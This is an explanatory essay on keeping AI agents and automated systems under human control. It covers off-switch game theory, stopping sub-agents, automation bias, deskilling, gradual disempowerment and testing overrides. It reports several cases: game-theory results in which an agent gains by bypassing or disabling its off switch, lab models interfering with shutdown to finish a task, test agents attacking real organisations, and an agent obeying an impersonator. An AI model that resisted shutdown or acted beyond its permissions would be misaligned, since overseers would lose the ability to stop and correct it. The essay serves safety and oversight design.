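Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer to a human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, who found that an agent acting on a person's underlying preferences can achieve more than one that follows a mistaken instruction. This is a fair argument for letting a machine disobey a toddler, but it is also a reason not to rely on the agent's incentives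 when a competent operator is supposed to make the final decision, since the agent would be judging the operator's competence.

The model also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant does not know which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and the person does not know which. All four combinations are equally likely:

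| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and blocking it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75, so the assistant has a reason to bypass even a person who makes no mistakes.

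Better communication can remove that reason. If the assistant says which version the code is for, the person can block both bad combinations, and the average rises to 2. An approval request should therefore include what the agent knows as well as what it proposes to do. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or letting the person and the assistant communicate only a little, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

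Garber and colleagues, citing Freedman and Gleave, note that the original result also holds only if asking the human carries no penalty. In the earlier example, a robot that is 95% confident gains only 1 point by deferring to a perfect judge, so losing 2 points to delay would make acting the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot can learn about the human's preferences elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

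The most useful replies to these objections are modest. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. That uncertainty is not sufficient, as the 95% row shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead narrows the goal, requiring only that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A designer could then exclude the toddler, but someone would have to list the circumstances.

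Another approach is to penalise an agent for ignoring a stop. With a penalty of 100, however, the agent still gains by ignoring the stop if the task is worth 150. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely large, so the designer must rank the stop command above every other objective. The priority multiplexer likewise chooses between commands by rank, regardless of their size.

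None of these models establishes how a real AI agent will behave. In laboratory tests, some leading AI models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez takes this as evidence that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

### Putting the stop outside the agent

An operator can stop an AI agent without the model's cooperation. When a language model "sends an email", it only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries out. As Perez points out, people can stop that program by conventional means, such as closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. For this to work, the agent must not be able to change those controls.

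Stopping AI agents is difficult because there may be many of them. The AI company can switch off the model, the business using it can close accounts, and a cloud provider can shut down a server, but each may control only part of the system. A user who takes over an agent's browser stops activity in that browser, but not a sub-agent working elsewhere. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a logistics agent and sees a confirmation on screen while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments.

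A company can use a *register of delegated tasks* that lists every sub-agent, the agent that started it, its permissions and any jobs it has scheduled. The program that launches agents should keep the register, because the agents themselves might leave something out. If no sub-agent can start without an entry, the operator has a complete list of what to stop.

Expiring permissions also limit the damage if a stop order gets lost, but the monthly permissions that tie an agent to its owner last far too long for this. A sub-agent with a five-minute permission can continue for at most five minutes after its last renewal. But a hundred such agents would need 1,200 renewals an hour, and if the renewal service failed, all of them would stop within five minutes, some halfway through a job.

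Each sub-agent also needs its own *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account. If several agents share a key, the operator cannot cut off one without cutting off the others. A cancelled key may keep working for a while, because some services accept a key until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. This is another reason to keep expiry times short.

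Finally, confirmation that an agent has stopped has to come from outside the agent, because a message that says "stopped" doesn't prove that it has. The bank can confirm that it has refused a payment, and the server can confirm that a program is no longer running. Eurasia Review recommends treating missing evidence as a separate condition, in which control is "unverified" and the operator reduces the system's permissions. The operator's screen should likewise show "stop requested" until the outside records arrive.

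If the operator stops the sub-agents first, the main agent may treat them as crashed and start replacements. The system should therefore block new sub-agents before taking any other step. It can then cancel the permissions and scheduled jobs, deal with half-finished work, and collect the confirmations.

#### Who may give the order?

An agent can also be too obedient. In a case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator rights. As with vehicles, a person in the control room should be able to suspend an agent without logging in, but commands that do more than stop it, such as deleting files or transferring rights, should require proof of identity.

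### A worked example: the deposits that kept going out

The imaginary shore centre has made Dina the owner of its berth-booking agent. The main agent has given a list of berths to a payment sub-agent, which pays a €2,000 deposit every three minutes. Another sub-agent searches for free berths, and a scheduler will order tugs at 02:30. At 02:10 port staff call to say the agent has been using the wrong length for ship B. Dina presses "stop".

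| Time | Only the main agent receives the order | The order covers everything on the register |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The main agent stops. The screen shows "Agent stopped" | The system blocks new sub-agents, cancels all permissions and deletes the tug order. The screen shows "Stop requested, 2 of 4 confirmed" |
| 02:12 | **The sub-agent pays a deposit** | The bank refuses the payment |
| 02:13 | Nothing changes | The last two confirmations arrive, and the screen shows "4 of 4 confirmed" |
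| 02:15–02:39 | **The sub-agent pays nine more deposits** | No payments |
| 02:30 | **The scheduler orders the tugs** | No tugs |
| 02:40 | Dina notices the payments and rings the bank | Dina is already looking for a new berth |

In the first version, the main agent has stopped, as the screen shows. The screen is still misleading, because the payment sub-agent already has its list and its own access to the bank account and can continue without the main agent. The missed order costs €20,000 in deposits, plus tug fees.

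Suppose the centre has a register but the bank does not receive the cancellation. If the sub-agent last renewed its five-minute permission at 02:09, it expires at 02:14, so one payment of €2,000 goes through instead of ten.

Even a perfect stop does not recover the deposits paid before 02:10. It may also leave ship B without a berth if the agent had cancelled the old booking but not yet made a new one. Dina needs a record of everything the agent has done, and she or a colleague has to know how to book a berth by telephone.

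### How quickly did people stop real agents?

In most recorded cases of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from a public incident database, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, operators of agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, rather than the legal authority. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the models' judgement and on which incidents people report. Two incidents from July 2026 give more detail about timing.

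The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines.

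An hour is a reasonable time for people who first had to work out what was happening, but the activity had begun up to three days before the alert. General security monitoring caught it after the fact because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and is adding live monitoring that can flag or block such actions.

OpenAI took much longer to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The details of 16 July and of the conversation on 20 July come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

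| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent with internet access that it should not have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, makes repairs and later resumes its tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI, apparently unaware of its own role, asks whether it is affected |
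| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learns that it already has, and makes the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI began stopping runs eight days after the compromise started and six days after it ended. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which would make the delay ten days. OpenAI's technical report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its summary dates the first stops to 19 July. On any of these dates, the stops came too late to affect the attack on Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

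A faster stop button would have made little difference in either case, because most of the delay came before the alert. At OpenAI, the warning also did not reach the right people. One team had seen signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of those signs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the company knew what had happened when it improved the monitors for its review. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had not seen.

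The company now also requires staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the agents might have carried on while people investigated. A 30-minute limit would have been a great improvement in July, but Dina's payment sub-agent could make ten payments in that time. OpenAI intends eventually to automate shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the human delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

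## How people lose control once decisions are fully delegated

OpenAI's 30-minute limit helps only if someone on duty can still judge an alert and stop the agents. Under *full delegation*, the AI decides and acts without a human reviewing its decisions at the time. People may then keep the formal right to override the AI but lose the ability to do so. This can happen because the system acts too fast, people stop checking it, their skills decay, or the organisation can no longer run without it. A system that acts too fast can cause damage within minutes, but the other three problems usually take months or years to develop, which makes them easier to miss.

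### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn. The details below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

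Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest the function.

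In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, so the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth server.

| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens |
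| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping. Senior staff see a large position building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, **which activates Power Peg there too** |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

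Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the router, but no procedure covered when to do so. Their monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares also went into an account that held positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to trace. Technicians made the problem worse by removing the newest code while the system was still connected to the market. Removing it was a sensible guess, since a new release is often the cause when a system breaks.

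The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. At that rate, even an operator who disconnected the router after one minute would have left the firm with almost $150 million in positions. The best chance to intervene came in the hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the e-mails sent during that time as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

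### Kill switches and rate limits for trading firms

American rules rely mainly on automatic limits. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which already applied in 2012, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The chief executive has to certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

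The European Union also requires a kill switch. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds.

A kill switch would have shortened Knight's 45 minutes, but cancelling orders does not undo trades. The automatic limit therefore has to contain the damage until somebody presses the button. A designer can work out how strict it has to be:

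$$\text{highest acceptable loss per minute} = \frac{\text{loss the firm can bear}}{\text{minutes that staff need to respond}}$$

A firm that can bear a loss of $5 million and needs ten minutes to respond has to keep possible losses below $500,000 a minute. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, twenty times that limit.

Rate limits also block legitimate work. Brokers are busiest when prices move fast, and staff who keep hitting a limit on those days will ask for a higher one. Comparing what enters the system with what leaves it causes fewer false alarms. Knight's router had no good reason to buy more shares than customers had ordered, and the SEC criticised the firm for not making this comparison. A similar check on a payment agent would block any payment that does not match an approved invoice.

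### When approval becomes a habit

Making an AI wait for approval is another way to slow it down, but this works only if the person examines what they approve. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to report. Some also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

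#### How people supervise a programming agent

Newer evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, its AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent approve its own. New users do this throughout about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users who have had about 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

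These figures may mean that experienced users have replaced routine approval with real supervision, watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would be better than approving every step without reading it. But the increase is only four interruptions per hundred turns, and new users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action when the agent asks. If refusals were counted along with interruptions, the gap between the two groups might be smaller, or new users might even step in more often.

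The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who found the agent reliable. Anthropic also notes that some users may have been changing the settings to match preferences they already had. Most importantly, interruption rates do not show whether users stopped harmful actions or only slow and annoying ones. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more freedom than users give them. Even if that is correct, users might still fail to catch a mistake.

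#### Approving targets

Military targeting has the same problem with far higher stakes. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and proposes targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, from an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If 50 people each spent ten hours a day reviewing targets, that increase would cut their time per target from 30 minutes to six. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

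The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, even though the system was wrong in up to 10% of cases. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites this as an example of overreliance. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts had to check each target independently. A rule requiring such checks does not show how carefully people carry them out.

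#### Planting errors on purpose

One remedy is to add *seeded errors*, deliberate mistakes that a careful reviewer should catch. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. One reason to do this is that people miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

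Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This is good evidence for showing people real failures before they rely on a system, but weaker evidence that seeding errors keeps them careful for years.

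Errors seeded to test reviewers need their own safeguard. If a reviewer approves a fake payment, a separate program has to block it before the money leaves. For weapons, errors should be seeded only in exercises, because a fake target could take a real one's place in the queue. Managers should avoid using the results mainly to punish people, because a reviewer who has six minutes for a 30-minute job will miss errors however hard they try.

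### Skills that people no longer practise

A reviewer who catches a mistake may still have to do the job without the AI, but reliable machines leave people out of practice at stepping in. This "irony of automation" goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts the designers don't know how to automate. These parts include taking over in abnormal situations, which takes more skill than usual.

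Bainbridge also noticed that the effect is delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still rely on that experience. Their successors never acquire it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

#### The endoscopists in Poland

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could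 compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its arrival.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he attributed it partly to overreliance on AI.

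But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting lists. The centres performed almost twice as many of these colonoscopies in the second period. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and the endoscopists may have been more rushed. The study was also observational, so nobody assigned some endoscopists to use AI and others to work without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

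With the AI switched on, the endoscopists in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either their own performance had dropped so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain at least part of the fall without any loss of skill.

#### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

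In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate but is not identical to it.

| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
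|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists did better with the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The trial was not randomised either, and it was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

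Based on the two studies, skill loss from a few months of AI use is plausible but unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Neither study covers the people Bainbridge worried about most, the generation that learns the job with the AI already there.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A ship's operator might likewise remember how to turn the rudder but struggle to work out where the ship will be in ten minutes.

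#### Working by hand on purpose

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. In 2013, the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions. In medicine, experts quoted by The Decoder have called for doctors to practise regularly without AI and for their performance to be monitored.

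The Polish study leaves it unclear whether scheduled manual work preserves skill. In the second period, the endoscopists performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies, almost half, without AI. That much practice did not prevent the decline, if it was a real loss of skill. If the decline came from the change in patients instead, the study provides little evidence about practice. A cautious employer should schedule manual work and also measure the results, as the centres did.

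Operators working manually make mistakes that the AI would have avoided, so manual practice makes most sense on easy jobs, with the AI monitoring in the background and ready to warn them. Operators then keep practising the whole task, including the decisions, and their mistakes do little harm.

### When the organisation cannot run without the AI

Even skilled people cannot take over if there are too few of them. A Pentagon official said that Maven had replaced work people used to do by moving data between eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A headquarters that plans its operations around thousands of AI-generated targets a day could still switch Maven off, but commanders are unlikely to do so in the middle of a war because they would then have to fight much more slowly.

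Dependence on a supplier also makes it harder to keep control. Anthropic's Claude helped flag possible targets in the war with Iran. By May 2026, the Pentagon was in a legal battle with Anthropic over limits the company wanted to place on the use of its technology. A customer that depends on a model needs to know how it would operate without it.

#### The Chinese ship

Commanders can also depend on AI without knowing it. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false, AI-linked intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the account.

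According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

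Humans made every decision here, and they eventually used their power to stop. But for most of that time, they were relying on a report that was formatted to look as reliable as any other. A note at the top saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the check days earlier. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying the output of such tools.

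#### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (last rewritten in January 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot stay within the time and area its operator intended must end the attack or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and again before use.

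The directive covers weapons, so it did not apply to the analyst's chatbot. It also does not define how much judgement is "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes disagreement even over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. Even if that is true of every strike, it does not show how much the humans knew.

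The policy may soon change, or may already have changed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, a period that ended in September. The article also describes a new targeting doctrine, approved in April, which envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them. Humans could then veto an action, but it would no longer need their approval to begin. The doctrine's reasons for this include the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI, but it also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems.

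#### Old data can mislead people too

Removing AI would not by itself restore good judgement. In February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building was no longer a naval facility. The note never reached the official target database because the two systems were not connected. People reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

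Maven was in use on the day of the strike, but stale data would probably have misled a human planner too. Some experts think more AI could help, for example by comparing targets with public maps. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. In Minab, several reviews relied on the same wrong entry, so the number of people who approved the target gave little protection.

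#### A plan for running without the AI

The shipping company Maersk had to work without its computers in June 2017, after the NotPetya cyberattack. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and that volumes meanwhile dropped by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand. No AI was involved, and the 20% figure is the company's own. The case still suggests that a large organisation can improvise if enough of its people know how the work is done. A company that had automated those people's jobs would have found this much harder.

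The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for outside computer services that support critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently. An AI model that approves loans could be such a service.

The plan for the imaginary shore centre starts with a count of ships and operators. Suppose the centre runs 12 ships with four operators on duty, and each operator can steer only one ship by hand. If the AI controllers fail, eight ships have to wait at anchor or in open water. If the area has safe waiting places for only six, two ships have nowhere safe to wait, and the centre should either run fewer ships or have more operators on call. The centre has to repeat this count whenever it adds a ship, because each added ship needs another operator or another safe waiting place.

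### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the worry about dependence to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control to AI without a machine deceiving people or seizing power, although most accounts of such a loss involve one or the other.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work, institutions that use it will outcompete those that do not, and will have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need.

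Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can lobby governments for friendlier rules, and AI-written news and entertainment can make those rules seem normal. At each step, somebody could in theory reverse the decision, but only by accepting a loss that competitors avoid. The Pentagon's appeal to its adversaries' progress illustrates this pressure. Eventually, they argue, people might be unable to recover their influence, even if every AI system had done what its owner wanted.

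Critics dispute that last step. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that this failure is plausible if developers can easily make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. People with loyal and capable AI advisers could presumably see the danger coming and act on it. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power, which calls for different precautions. Another reply is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners, for example, own property and vote, and governments listen to them closely.

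The reply about pensioners is weaker than it looks, because pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the government still needs. States that live on oil revenue may be a closer comparison. Many depend little on taxes from their citizens and give those citizens little say, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one source of popular influence, but it does not establish that they would survive losing nearly all of them at once.

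Greenblatt's objection depends on whether good advice is enough. A shipping company's AI adviser might correctly warn that the industry is losing the ability to sail without AI, but the company could still go bankrupt if it alone paid for extra crew. Advice helps with such a problem only if the companies can agree on a common rule or a government imposes one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and working on aligning whole systems instead of single models. These proposals are much less developed than a kill switch or a manual shift, and nobody has yet tested them at the scale of whole systems.

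## Testing that the override works

An override on a single ship, robot or software agent is much easier to test than a remedy for a whole society. Whoever decides whether to accept the system can give it commands, break parts of it and record what happens. They should not assume a regulator has already done so. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft of the UN's 2026 regulations on automated driving relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests.

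### Six acceptance tests

The table uses ship B as the example. The order of the tests matters because timing an operator is of little use if the commands never reach the rudder. Buyer and supplier should agree on every limit in writing before the first test. Otherwise, they may accept a four-second stop just because that was the test result.

| Test | What the tester does | What to measure | What counts as failure |
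|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Command path | Gives each override command from the real desk over the real link, then repeats it with the AI's computer frozen | Time from the operator's hand to the rudder | The rudder moves late or not at all, or the screen reports a movement that has not happened |
| 2. Ranking of commands | Sends conflicting commands from every pair of sources, with pauses | Which order reaches the rudder | Any departure from the agreed order of priority, even for one command |
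| 3. Takeover without warning | Stages a danger during an ordinary shift | Time until the operator notices it, has control and has made the ship safe | The ship would have hit something |
| 4. Lost link | Cuts the connection at the worst moments | Time until the ship detects the loss, and what it does then and on reconnecting | Nobody is steering, the ship enters the wrong fallback state, or it carries out an old command |
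| 5. Simultaneous claims | Has two operators and a program claim the ship at almost the same moment | Who has control, and whom each screen names | Two holders, no holder, a wrong name, or a program that displaces a human |
| 6. Stop under heavy load | Presses "stop" while all the ships raise alarms and the computers and network are at full load | The slowest stop, measured at the machine | Any stop that exceeds the limit |

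The ranking test needs 20 cases, because five sources of commands make ten pairs and either source in a pair may start first. The operator should also let go of the controls for longer than the longest timeout. The warehouse robot that drove off half a second after its operator released the joystick would have passed a test in which the operator kept steering. The tester also has to check any case where the design gives the software priority. The port crane, for example, fails the test if an operator can restart it while it is still stopping for a person on the rails.

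For the third test, the centre can show a simulated fishing boat on the real desk while the ship crosses empty water and a second officer stands by with separate controls. Some trials should have no alarm, because software that mistakes a boat for a buoy will not raise one. The simulation also has to be realistic, which a buyer can check by running a few of the same trials with a real boat at a safe distance and comparing the operators' times. UN News reports that the UN's new driving regulations similarly require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible.

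Lost links are hardest to test when the machine cannot simply stop. In the University of York piece, McDermid considers an automatic move to a minimum-risk state the hardest kind of control to assure, because the system must keep operating safely despite faults, including faults in the AI. The tester should therefore combine the lost link with a second fault, such as a failed position sensor. The tester should also cut the connection just after the ship has blocked the AI controller and before the operator has confirmed control. Short interruptions need their own trials, since a link that fails for one second in every three may never stay down long enough to trigger the fallback.

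A script can run the fifth test thousands of times, which is worthwhile because some faults appear only when two claims arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. The sixth test has to put the staff under heavy load as well as the computers. No test of the robotaxis' processors would have revealed the backlog that overwhelmed the company's staff during the San Francisco power cut. For software agents, the tester can start a hundred sub-agents and stop them all. The tester should keep timing until the bank and the servers confirm the stop, regardless of what the main agent reports.

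### What a number of trials can show

Suppose the ship stops correctly in 59 trials out of 59. If its true failure rate were 5%, the probability of such a clean series would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

A system that bad would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Jose (2023) gives the general formula for the number of trials without a failure:

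$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence and $R$ is the reliability to be shown. For 99% reliability, meaning a failure rate below 1%, the formula gives 299 trials.

Even a stop that fails almost one time in twenty can get through 59 trials without a failure. The test can also reject a fairly good system, since one with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. A buyer who wants to tolerate one failure can plan 93 trials instead, because at most one failure in 93 supports the same claim.

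Testers have to fix the plan before the trials begin. A supplier who repeats the series of 59 trials until one finishes without a failure has a 63% chance of getting such a series within 20 attempts, even if the system fails 5% of the time. If engineers change the system after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty-nine presses of the same button in one afternoon, with the same battery, weather and satellite, may provide little more evidence than one press. Even slight correlation between failures can make the claim far too optimistic. The tester should spread the trials over different days, operators, sea conditions and restarts, and should not apply the result to conditions the trials did not cover.

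### Faults that hide in a stop circuit

An emergency stop may sit unused for a year. If a relay sticks in March, nobody notices until somebody tests the circuit or needs it. Suppose dangerous faults occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and staff test the circuit every $T$ hours. A fault then stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the *average probability of failure on demand* is roughly

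$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.00001$, or about one dangerous fault in 11 years, a yearly test gives $0.00001 \times 8{,}760 / 2 \approx 0.044$, so the stop would fail about one time in 23. A monthly test with the same hardware gives about 0.0037, or one time in 270.

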